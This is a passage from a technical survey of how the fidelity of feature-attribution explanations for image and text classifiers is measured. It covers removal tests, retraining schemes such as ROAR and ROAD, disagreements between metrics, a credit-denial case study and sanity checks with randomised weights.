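Chrysostomou and Aletras also rescale both measures to account for the classifier's output on an empty text. Removing every word from the example lowers the probability by 0.85, which gives the empty text a sufficiency of 0.15. The rescaled comprehensiveness is 0.50/0.85, or 0.59, and the rescaled sufficiency is (0.60 − 0.15)/0.85, or 0.53. They average the results over the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, since nobody knows in advance how many words an explanation should contain.

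### Faithfulness correlation and infidelity

The measures so far use only the order of the scores. Two others also use their sizes. Faithfulness correlation removes many random sets of features S and compares the total score of each set with the change in the output:

Faithfulness correlation = corr over S of [Σ_{i in S} φ_i , f(x) − f(x with S at its baseline)]

Infidelity subtracts a random change I from the input and averages the squared error of the scores' prediction:

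Infidelity = average over I of [Σ_i I_i φ_i − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

The change can add noise or set some features to their baseline values. Lower infidelity is better. Doubling every score does not change the correlation but usually changes the infidelity.

Which method has the lower infidelity can depend on how the tester changes the input. For the earlier function f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1), occlusion scores both features 0 and Shapley values score both 0.5. If the tester always deletes one feature, the output stays at 1, so occlusion has an infidelity of 0 and Shapley values have 0.25. If the tester always deletes both, the output falls by 1, so occlusion has an infidelity of 1 and Shapley values have 0.

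### The off-distribution problem

All of these tests share a serious flaw. A photograph with half its pixels blacked out is an off-distribution input, unlike anything in the classifier's training data. If the output falls, the cause may be the lost evidence or just that the image is unlike the training data.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Their ResNet-50 network correctly classified 76.68% of test photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of pixels therefore held most of the information needed for the task, and the original network failed mainly because it had not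 been trained on such images.

This can make a bad attribution look good. Hooker and colleagues built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. Removing those should have done no harm, but the trained model's accuracy fell quickly.

The replacement values can also add evidence. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, give the example of a classifier that separates black cats from white cats. Blacking out the most important parts of a black cat may make the classifier more confident that the cat is black. They also found that confidence often fell unsteadily in real deletion tests. For Integrated Gradients on a ResNet-50, Kendall's τ, which measures how steadily confidence fell, was only 0.22, where 1 means a fall at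 every step.

### Is there a better baseline?

One remedy is to fill the gaps with something other than black. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) compared 11 baselines in *Back to the Baseline*, a manuscript posted in December 2025. The baselines included fixed colours, noise, local averages, shuffled pixels and images with some of their spatial frequencies removed. A good baseline should remove information and keep the image in distribution. They measured the first by the fall in the logits and the second by the image's distance from the nearest training example in the network's internal representation. None of the 11 did both well. Baselines that removed more information also pushed images further from the training distribution.

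Deletion rankings of attribution methods depended heavily on the baseline. Insertion rankings were much more stable, but this was because the test starts with an image made entirely of baseline, and 80% of the score came from steps at which the image was still far off-distribution. Picard and colleagues conclude that insertion mostly rewards methods that quickly bring the network back to familiar inputs.

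They also prove that the choice of baseline affects which methods score best, even when the classifier is a plain weighted sum. Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion get the best possible deletion scores with a zero baseline. If the tester adds uniform noise instead, gradients and SmoothGrad score best. In the earlier investment forecast, zeroing ranks x₁ first because its contribution is larger, while noise ranks x₂ first because its weight is larger. The proof matches the pattern Han and colleagues found on tabular data. A single deletion score with one baseline therefore does not show that a method is better in general.

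Picard and colleagues propose optimising a baseline image for each network so that the activations feeding the last layer are close to zero. This baseline had a better trade-off than the other 11, although the optimisation is not guaranteed to find the best such image.

### ROAR: retrain after removal

Hooker and colleagues dealt with unfamiliar inputs by making them familiar. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

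1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall counts as a better attribution.

They tested 18 versions of attribution methods on three image datasets and trained five networks for each condition. Gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients all did worse than a random ranking of the pixels, on every dataset and at every level of removal. These three methods also did no better than an edge-detection filter that ignores the network. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than the random ranking too. Two variants did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy derivatives before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes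 their variance.

These results are weaker evidence against the attribution methods than they seem, because retraining tests a different network from the one being explained. For example, a classifier might recognise huskies only by the snow behind them, and an attribution might correctly highlight the snow. ROAR removes the snow and trains a new network, which learns to recognise the dog. Accuracy stays high, so the correct attribution scores badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the original one and that accuracy may not drop while redundant information remains. They argue that a large drop is still good evidence that the removed pixels were informative to the original network. That seems reasonable, but we learn little about the attribution when accuracy doesn't drop.

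In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) identify a more specific reason why good methods can score worse than random rankings. A feature can have a negative score for one class because it is stronger evidence for another. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so these negative features stay in the image, and a new network can learn the class from them. With softmax probabilities, a feature can even raise a class's logit and still get a negative score for that class, because it raises the logits of other classes more. Cai and colleagues reproduced the worse-than-random results on three smaller image datasets.

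Their remedy is to keep the top-scoring features, remove the rest, and retrain only the last layer of the original network. This leaves most of the network being explained intact and makes the test about 100 times faster than with full retraining. Integrated Gradients came first in all the small experiments, but on ImageNet it did barely better than random for SwinT, a transformer. Cai and colleagues suggest that effects may have cancelled along the path it integrates over, as they do for (x₁ − x₂)² at (1, 1), where both features score 0.

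They defend the new test partly on the grounds that it ranks Integrated Gradients first, as they expected from theory. This is somewhat circular, since such a test is meant to check whether theoretically attractive methods work. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top features and retraining fully, and found that this barely separated the methods.

### ROAD: the shape of the hole

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found that retraining causes another problem. If the tester fills all the removed pixels with the same colour, the retrained network can detect which pixels are missing, and the outline of the hole may reveal the class. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good attribution marks the object and the tester deletes it, but the retrained network can still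 learn to answer from the position of the hole.

Rong and colleagues express this with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let x′ be the altered image, C the class and M the mask that records which pixels are missing. Then:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second term is the class information in the mask. The third term offsets the second, but it is zero if the mask is visible in the image.

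The leak was large. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network trained only on the masks, with no pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Rong and colleagues' test, ROAD (remove and debias), disguises which pixels were removed. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, giving weight 1/6 to each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 to each of the four diagonal ones, and then adds a little noise. Where missing pixels touch, it solves for all of their values together. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was about 0 when a fixed colour replaced the missing pixels and about 0.6 when ROAD filled them in.

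Retraining also became almost unnecessary, since rankings with and without it had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR. Some inconsistency remained, and agreement between the two orders does not prove that either is right. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) adds that ROAD's way of filling in removed pixels depends on neighbouring pixels being similar, which restricts it to images.

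Blurring an attribution map before testing it can improve its result on both ROAR and ROAD. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found that blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81, even though it uses only the map and so cannot add information about the classifier. Another simple filter did almost as well.

Blurring might genuinely improve a map by averaging out noise. But Song and colleagues also tested two removals that ignore the network, using photographs of birds. When they removed a random half of the pixels, retrained networks still reached 71% accuracy, compared with 28% when they removed one random rectangle of the same area. ROAR therefore gives better scores for removing solid blobs, whether or not they match what the network uses. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two winning methods seemed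 to remove whole objects, so part of that success may have come from the shape of the masks.

### F-Fidelity: train once on random holes

Zheng and colleagues avoid the leak by fine-tuning one copy of the classifier on inputs masked at random, with up to a fraction β of the features missing. Because the masks do not depend on any attribution, their shapes cannot reveal the class, and the same copy can be used to test every attribution method.

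The test then removes a random subset of the top-scoring features, never more than the maximum removed from an input during the copy's fine-tuning. Suppose β is 10%, the image has 1,000 pixels and an attribution marks 400 of them as top-scoring. The test removes at most 100 of those 400, repeats this with different random choices, and records the average drop in accuracy.

Zheng and colleagues tested the measure on attribution maps mixed with increasing amounts of random noise, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. The table gives the correlation between that ranking and the one each measure produced when top-scoring features were removed, with signs set so that 1 means the correct order and −1 means the reverse. The third column shows random partial removal without fine-tuning.

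| Maps and dataset | Plain removal | ROAR | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the second row, plain removal and ROAR mostly ranked the noisier maps higher, and F-Fidelity did much better. In the other three rows, however, partial removal alone was already perfect, so fine-tuning was not the main source of the improvement there. When Zheng and colleagues removed low-scoring features instead, all four measures gave the right order. With an older type of language network and film-review sentences, plain removal was almost perfect.

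The check assumes that the original map is good and that noise makes it worse. Detecting added noise is also easier than deciding between two plausible methods. The cap on removal can make the test miss features that affect the output only when they are removed together. If a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant" and the test can remove only one, the output never changes. The fine-tuned copy is closer to the original classifier than a ROAR network is, but it is still a different model. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids this difference by training the classifier itself to handle missing words before anyone explains it.

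### FUD: fill the gap with something realistic

Zhu and colleagues keep the original classifier and try to make the altered image realistic. Their test, FUD, uses a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture through many small corrections. FUD keeps the top-scoring pixels fixed, replaces the others with noise, and uses the generator to fill them in. A higher class probability on the finished image means a better attribution.

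The danger is that the generator restores the evidence that the test was meant to remove. Picard and colleagues raise this objection to infilling in general: if a classifier recognises huskies by snow, a generator asked to replace the snowy background will probably paint more snow. FUD counters this by moving the unfixed pixels in the direction

∇ log P(x) − ∇ log P(y | x)

plus random noise. The first term makes the image more like a real photograph, and the second makes it look less like class y to the classifier. FUD leaves out the second term at first, because the classifier's derivatives mean little while the image is mostly noise.

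Zhu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with 11 attribution methods. They used a detector of off-distribution inputs, where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. On a ResNet-50, the detector scored 0.90 for insertion and deletion images but 0.69 for FUD images. Confidence also fell more steadily as pixels disappeared, and τ for Integrated Gradients rose from 0.22 to 0.69.

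These figures show that the inputs are more realistic, though still detectable. FUD could still rank attribution methods incorrectly, since an image can look natural and contain the wrong evidence. Because of the second term, the classifier's own derivatives also help to shape the test images, and Zhu and colleagues accept that this term could destabilise a test of unimportant features. Each altered image takes a few seconds to generate. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) takes a similar approach to text, replacing high-scoring words with alternatives that keep the passage fluent.

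### AIM: replace features with adversarial values

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, need neither retraining nor a generator. They first make an adversarial copy of the input, which differs from it by small changes chosen to increase the classifier's error. To "remove" a feature, they copy in its value from the adversarial version. They then compare accuracy when the least important features go first (L) with accuracy when the most important go first (M):

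ABC = (1/K) Σ_k [Acc(x_k^L) − Acc(x_k^M)] / [Acc(x₀) − Acc(x_all)]

Here x₀ is the original input and x_all is the input with every feature replaced. ABC stands for area between curves, and higher is better. If we use probabilities from the four-patch example instead of accuracy and stop after two patches, the gaps are 0.45 and 0.55. Their average, 0.50, divided by 0.85 is 0.59.

For random scores the two curves should coincide, so ABC should be close to 0. Hsieh and colleagues found that AIM generally came closer to this result than filling with zeros or neighbouring values did. They also tested how closely the two removal orders agreed on which attribution methods were best. AIM had the highest agreement in 30 of 48 settings across images, audio and brain recordings. For images, it led in only five of nine settings, and a version of ROAD led in four. Hsieh and colleagues caution that high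 agreement does not guarantee an unbiased test.

AIM also measures something closer to sensitivity than to the effect of removal, since it finds where small adversarial changes do the most damage. Such a change leaves a dog's ear looking like a dog's ear, so a person can still see the evidence. Because the changes come from the classifier's derivatives, AIM may favour attribution methods that also use derivatives.

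### Comparing with random scores

Random scores are a useful baseline even without these repairs. Chrysostomou and Aletras trained BERT, a widely used language network, to classify reviews, then tested it on reviews from the same source and from other sources. They expected attributions to have less fidelity on reviews from other sources, but in many cases comprehensiveness and sufficiency rose. The results for random scores often rose too, so a higher number did not necessarily mean a better explanation.

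Some methods did no better than random scores. For a network trained on reviews of musical instruments and tested on reviews of groceries, random scores and gradient × input both had a comprehensiveness of 0.27, while DeepLIFT had 0.25 and plain attention weights had 0.22. When a network trained on Yelp reviews classified film-review sentences, random scores and Integrated Gradients both had a sufficiency of 0.41.

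Attribution methods could also do worse than random scores on familiar text. For a network trained and tested on grocery reviews, DeepLIFT had a comprehensiveness of 0.15 and random scores had 0.20. The method that multiplies attention weights by their derivatives beat random scores in every test, with a comprehensiveness of 0.51 in the instruments-to-groceries case. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting an attribution method on unfamiliar data only if it beats random scores there, and using the size of the gap as the measure of fidelity.

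## Do the measures of fidelity agree?

Two testers can apply the same measure of fidelity to the same two attributions and rank them in opposite orders. For f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1), a tester who removes only single features gets an infidelity of 0 for occlusion and 0.25 for Shapley values. Removing both features together gives 1 for occlusion and 0 for Shapley values. A tester who weights all three possible removals equally gets 1/3 for occlusion and 1/6 for Shapley values. Shapley values have the lower infidelity whenever more than a fifth of the removals take out both features.

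Different measures can also contradict each other. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a classifier with four features whose output is 20 when all four are present. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They then compared three attributions:

| Scores | Infidelity (lower is better) | Output lost when only the top two features stay (lower is better) | Output lost when the top two features go (higher is better) |
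| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The last two columns show sufficiency and comprehensiveness without rescaling. Each attribution scores best on one measure, and the one with a perfect infidelity score ranks last on the other two. The classifier is fairly ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its output.

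### What the benchmarks found

In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 362 publications on automatic measures of explanation quality and sorted the measures into 41 groups, not all of them about fidelity.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020) tested measures of fidelity with methods from psychometrics, which studies how consistently exams and questionnaires measure things. The measures did not appear to capture the same property. Their results depended heavily on whether the tester replaced pixels with zeros or noise, and on whether the tester started with the most or the least important pixels.

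Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They applied 14 measures, most of them measures of fidelity, to 256 correctly classified images from each of eight datasets. For each attribution method, they checked whether images that scored high on one measure also scored high on another. The correlations between different measures were mostly low. They were higher between versions of one measure that differed only in the replacement value. On ImageNet, versions that used the average colour, blur or noise had correlations of 0.54 to 0.92. However, a correlation across images does not show that two replacement values favour the same attribution method, and Picard and colleagues found that the ranking of methods by deletion depended heavily on the replacement value.

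Even a single measure often ranked the methods differently from image to image. Gevaert and colleagues quantified this with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. The α values were fairly low for most measures, so a comparison on only a few images is unreliable.

The results also depended on the dataset. DeepSHAP is a relative of DeepLIFT that uses many baselines and requires more computation. It scored better than DeepLIFT on 60–80% of ImageNet images by most measures, but worse on a majority of handwritten digit images by almost all measures.

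Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, asked whether rankings of attribution methods carry over from one network to another. They compared 11 methods on three networks: ResNet-50, a convolutional network; ViT, a transformer trained to predict labels; and CLIP, a transformer trained to match images with captions. The images were ImageNet photographs and ten sets of medical images. Averaged over six measures and all datasets, SmoothGrad ranked first on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on ViT and occlusion on CLIP.

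These averages are shaky. On ImageNet, two of the six measures have identical values, and the main paper and its supplement give different average ranks for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 (2.67 and 4.50). The individual scores are more informative. Here are four of the methods on ImageNet, with insertion first (higher is better) and deletion second (lower is better):

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT | CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
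| Grad-CAM | 0.630 / 0.165 | 0.525 / 0.138 | 0.384 / 0.248 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.564 / 0.083 | 0.406 / 0.142 | 0.360 / 0.067 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.320 / 0.055 | 0.404 / 0.143 | 0.298 / 0.068 |
| Occlusion | 0.248 / 0.073 | 0.354 / 0.192 | 0.289 / 0.145 |

Insertion ranks these four methods in the same order on all three networks. Deletion ranks them differently on each network, although the top three are nearly tied on ViT. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM has the best insertion score of all 11 methods and the worst deletion score. For these photographs, switching from insertion to deletion can change a method's rank more than switching networks.

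Changing the kind of image can matter just as much. On photographs of blood cells, again with a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored worst of the 11 methods on both insertion (0.099) and deletion (0.094).

Kowsar and colleagues attribute the differences between ViT and CLIP to how the two networks were trained. This is plausible, but the networks also differ in patch size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. According to the supplement, the ViT used on ImageNet divides images into patches 16 pixels wide, while CLIP's patches are 32 pixels wide.

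### High scores without good explanations

An attribution can also score well without explaining anything. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues demonstrated this in 2021 with Fake-CAM, which gives every pixel a score of 1 except for one corner pixel, which gets 0, regardless of the image or classifier. Some measures multiply the image by the attribution map and record how far the classifier's confidence falls. Fake-CAM does almost perfectly on these because it leaves the image almost unchanged. It is less effective on insertion and deletion, which rank pixels by their scores, because nearly all of its scores are tied.

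Insertion has a subtler weakness, which *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) exposed by optimising insertion scores directly. Its method, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), searches for five nested masks that replace between 10% and 90% of the image while keeping the class's logit as high as possible, then averages the masks to produce the attribution. EQO got the highest insertion scores in the study, usually by a wide margin, but its maps were fragmented. In the main comparison, on two convolutional networks, its deletion scores were the worst or tied for worst. The same optimiser could also start from a black image and produce patterns that the network assigned to a requested class. It succeeded for more than 94% of requests on five of the six networks tested, and for 92.8% on the sixth.

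Zhang and McMillan suspected that the masked images reached the right class by a different route through the network. To test this, they looked at the channels (feature maps) of a late layer:

1. On the original image, switch off the channel whose loss lowers the class probability most. Repeat until the probability has fallen by half.
2. Run the insertion test again with all of those channels switched off.
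3. Divide the new insertion score by the ordinary one. The result is called ρ.

If ρ is close to 1, the masked images hardly need the channels that supported the original decision. Switching off the same number of random channels gave a ρ of about 0.995, so a low value is not just a sign of general damage. The results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet were:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | ρ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
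| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.382 |
| EQO | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 |
| EQO with ClipGrad | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 |

ClipGrad, in the last row, blocks any step of the optimisation that would move the network's internal values further from those for the original image. ClipGrad removes most of EQO's advantage on insertion, so most of that advantage probably came from the alternative route.

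The test is limited because the value of ρ depends on the layer, the stopping rule and what replaces a switched-off channel. A version for transformers, which masks image patches instead of channels, had an EQO of 0.453, slightly better than two established methods (0.462 and 0.467). Zhang and McMillan also note that more realistic replacement values, such as ROAD's, might limit the problem.

Whether EQO's map is faithful depends on what it is meant to show. The pixels it selects are enough to produce a high output when the rest of the image is blank, but they are a poor guide to how the network classified the original photograph.

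Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, take the opposite view of optimisation, arguing that if insertion and deletion measure something worth having, a method should aim for it directly. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to produce attributions and leaves the classifier unchanged. At each training step, it keeps a random number of the top-scoring pixels, replaces the others with black, blur or noise, and adjusts the second network so that the classifier's output stays high.

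Ra-NEM had the highest average insertion-minus-deletion score, 0.494, across four classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The runner-up averaged 0.455, but on only three of the classifiers, and RISE averaged 0.422. On VGG16, an older convolutional network, however, Ra-NEM came fifth, 0.139 behind RISE.

Møller and colleagues argue that varying the replacement values and the number of pixels makes it harder to exploit one version of the test. Including deletion in the score also penalises the imbalance that EQO showed. Ra-NEM also did well on another measure, the share of the image that a tester must black out to change the predicted class. For ResNet-50 this was 17% with Ra-NEM and 24% with RISE. But this measure also involves removing top-scoring pixels, so it is not independent evidence. Møller and colleagues did not test whether the classifier uses the same channels for masked images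 as for the originals. A high score on the measure that a method was trained to maximise shows that the training worked, but judging whether the explanation is good requires other evidence.

### The choices inside a measure

Shanklin and colleagues offer a way to locate these disagreements. They describe a measure of fidelity as three choices:

- **Comparisons:** which altered inputs to set against the original.
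- **Judging rule:** which response from the classifier counts in the attribution's favour.
- **Aggregation:** how to combine the judgements into one number.

In symbols, with x for the original input, x_ω for an altered one, e for the explanation and f for the classifier's output:

Fidelity(e) = A over ω of [ℓ(f(x), f(x_ω))]

Here ω runs over the comparisons, ℓ is the judging rule and A is the aggregation. The explanation can enter through the choice of comparisons, through the judging rule, or both. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight existing measures in this form, including these five:

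| Measure | Comparisons | What counts in favour | Aggregation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | A small error in the predicted change | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features at baseline | Larger falls for sets with larger total scores | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Top features removed | A large fall in output | One comparison |
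| Sufficiency | Only top features kept | A small fall in output | One comparison |
| Insertion | Top features restored step by step | A high output | Average |

In the example that opened this section, the two testers differed only in their comparisons. Infidelity and sufficiency also test different claims. Infidelity tests whether the scores predict how the output will change, while sufficiency tests whether the top features are enough to support the decision. The scheme covers only measures that alter inputs to a fixed classifier. It excludes ROAR, which retrains the classifier, and ρ, which switches off parts of the network.

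### Noisy instruments or different questions?

One explanation for the disagreement is that all the measures estimate the same quantity imperfectly, in which case better measures should agree more closely. Some of the disagreement seems to come from imprecise measurement. Faithfulness correlation on a large photograph, for example, might use 100 random sets of pixels out of an enormous number of possible sets. When Gevaert and colleagues repeated such a test 100 times on the same images, the results varied a lot. Removing random segments instead of random pixels made the results much more consistent.

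Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures differ mainly because the phrase "accurately describes the classifier" does not specify which claim has to be accurate, and each measure tests a different one. More precise measurement cannot settle this kind of disagreement. The two testers in the opening example disagree even though the example contains no noise.

This second account fits the evidence better, at least for contradictions like Grad-CAM ranking first on insertion and last on deletion. But the two accounts are compatible, and it is not always clear which applies. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of replacement value could be part of the question in one setting and a source of error in another. Similarly, removing segments instead of pixels reduces noise, but it also changes the question from which pixels matter to which regions matter.

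A third possibility is that people disagree about what fidelity is. Someone who thinks an attribution must reflect the network's internal computation will reject a map like EQO's, however well it scores on measures based only on outputs. Shanklin and colleagues assume that outputs are the standard, so their scheme cannot resolve that dispute.

If measures assess different things, testers need a reason for choosing one, or they can simply pick the measure that favours their own method. Shanklin and colleagues look for reasons in the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose.

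### The case of a refused loan

Shanklin and colleagues study the notices that US lenders send to people they refuse credit. They use the Wells Fargo procedure, which uses Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant and an approved profile among the factors. They prove that naming the factors with the largest shares is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores highest on a version of faithfulness correlation. This version resets groups of factors to the approved profile's values, weights the comparisons as in KernelSHAP, and correlates the fall in log-odds for each group with the fraction of the notice's factors in that group.

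The setting largely determines the choice of approved profile. A notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant rather than approving them, and one of its purposes is to show applicants where they fell short. Both considerations favour a profile close to the passing score. One of the two sample methods in the official interpretation uses such a profile, but the other does not, so the law does not strictly require it. The Wells Fargo procedure allows a profile near the passing score, but its illustration uses a strong applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every predictor.

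How to treat interactions between features remains an open question. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if corrected alone |
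| --- | --- | --- |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries, although correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the records had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

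Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case. But if either of two bad factors is enough to trigger the same penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would get credit for it, just as deleting only "superb" or only "brilliant" changed nothing. The rules include no method for dividing joint effects, and Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a replacement. They argue that a lender who ranks reasons by Shapley shares must explain why dividing responsibility should take priority over pointing applicants to the most useful correction. They leave the justification of the judging rule and the aggregation to future work.

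## Do attributions pass tests where the right answer is known?

Researchers struggle to draw firm conclusions from removal tests because nobody knows the correct attribution for an ordinary photograph. They have therefore created cases where they know part of the answer in advance. They can damage the classifier and check whether its explanations change, as they should, or plant a feature that the classifier has to use and check whether the attribution highlights it.

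### Random weights and random labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested attributions on classifiers damaged in two ways. In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, from the last layer back to the first, and recomputed the attribution after each step. In the label test, they trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its attributions should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

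The tests covered Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared maps using rank correlation and SSIM, a measure of how alike two images look.

| Method | After randomising weights | After shuffling labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | Signs change, but the object's outline remains | Signs change, but the object's outline remains |
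| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Map changes, but still covers most of the digit |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed. Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the failing methods' maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. Someone judging by eye could easily accept the outline of a bird as the reason for the label "bird".

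The mixed result for Integrated Gradients and gradient × input comes from multiplying by the input. For four pixels with values 0, 0, 1 and 1, where the zeros are background, a linear classifier with weights 2, −1, 3 and −2 gives gradient × input scores of 0, 0, 3 and −2. Replacing the weights with random values of −1, 4, −2 and 5 changes the scores to 0, 0, −2 and 5. The absolute values of the two sets of scores have a rank correlation of 0.78, because the background pixels score 0 whatever the weights are. When the signs are kept, the rank correlation is −1, and it would average 0 over many random draws of the weights.

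The test result for these methods depends on whether the tester keeps the signs of the attributions. On Inception, the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as Adebayo and colleagues randomised the last layers. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports the same for Integrated Gradients. It also reports that DeepLIFT and all the tested methods that leave the backward pass unmodified were sensitive to the weights.

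### Why some methods ignore the later layers

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves that guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain, in a simple convolutional network with random weights and enough filters.

Each unit in the first layer compares a small patch of the image with a random pattern and switches on only if the two match somewhat. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals on the backward pass, so it adds up the active units' patterns with positive weights only. These patterns all resemble the patch slightly, and their other details are random and cancel out, so the sum looks like the patch. The ordinary gradient keeps the negative weights, so the resemblances cancel too and the result is noise.

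Small filters make a low error easy to reach. For colour patches three pixels wide, Nie and colleagues calculate that on the order of a thousand filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1. They also tested a trained VGG-16 network on a photograph of a tabby cat. Guided backpropagation gave almost the same picture for "tabby" as for randomly chosen classes, while the gradient map changed a great deal. Deng and colleagues describe the theorem as proof that the method only recovers the input. That slightly overstates the result for trained networks, because the theorem assumes random weights and extends less directly to trained ones.

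Some versions of LRP fail for a different reason. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, studied rules that pass back only positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. They proved that under mild conditions a long product of such matrices sends every starting vector in the same direction. Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other one:

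| Layers passed | Relevance when explaining "cat" | Relevance when explaining "dog" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 |

After three layers, the explanations for "cat" and "dog" are nearly the same, and real networks have many more layers. Sixt and colleagues compared maps for the correct class with maps for a random class on 200 ImageNet photographs. SSIM was very close to 1 for the affected methods, meaning the maps were nearly identical, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

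Apart from the basic LRP rule, which amounts to gradient × input in ReLU networks, DeepLIFT was the only modified backward pass that was sensitive to the last layers. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, and when Sixt and colleagues removed that mixing, it failed too. They also confirmed that a bug in the 2018 code had kept guided backpropagation maps identical even after the early layers were randomized, but the bug did not cause the insensitivity to the last layers.

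### What a pass or a failure means

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task alone can cause a method to fail. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so trained and untrained networks may both respond mainly to it, in which case an accurate method gives similar maps for both. ImageNet photographs, which tend to have one centred object, could have the same effect.

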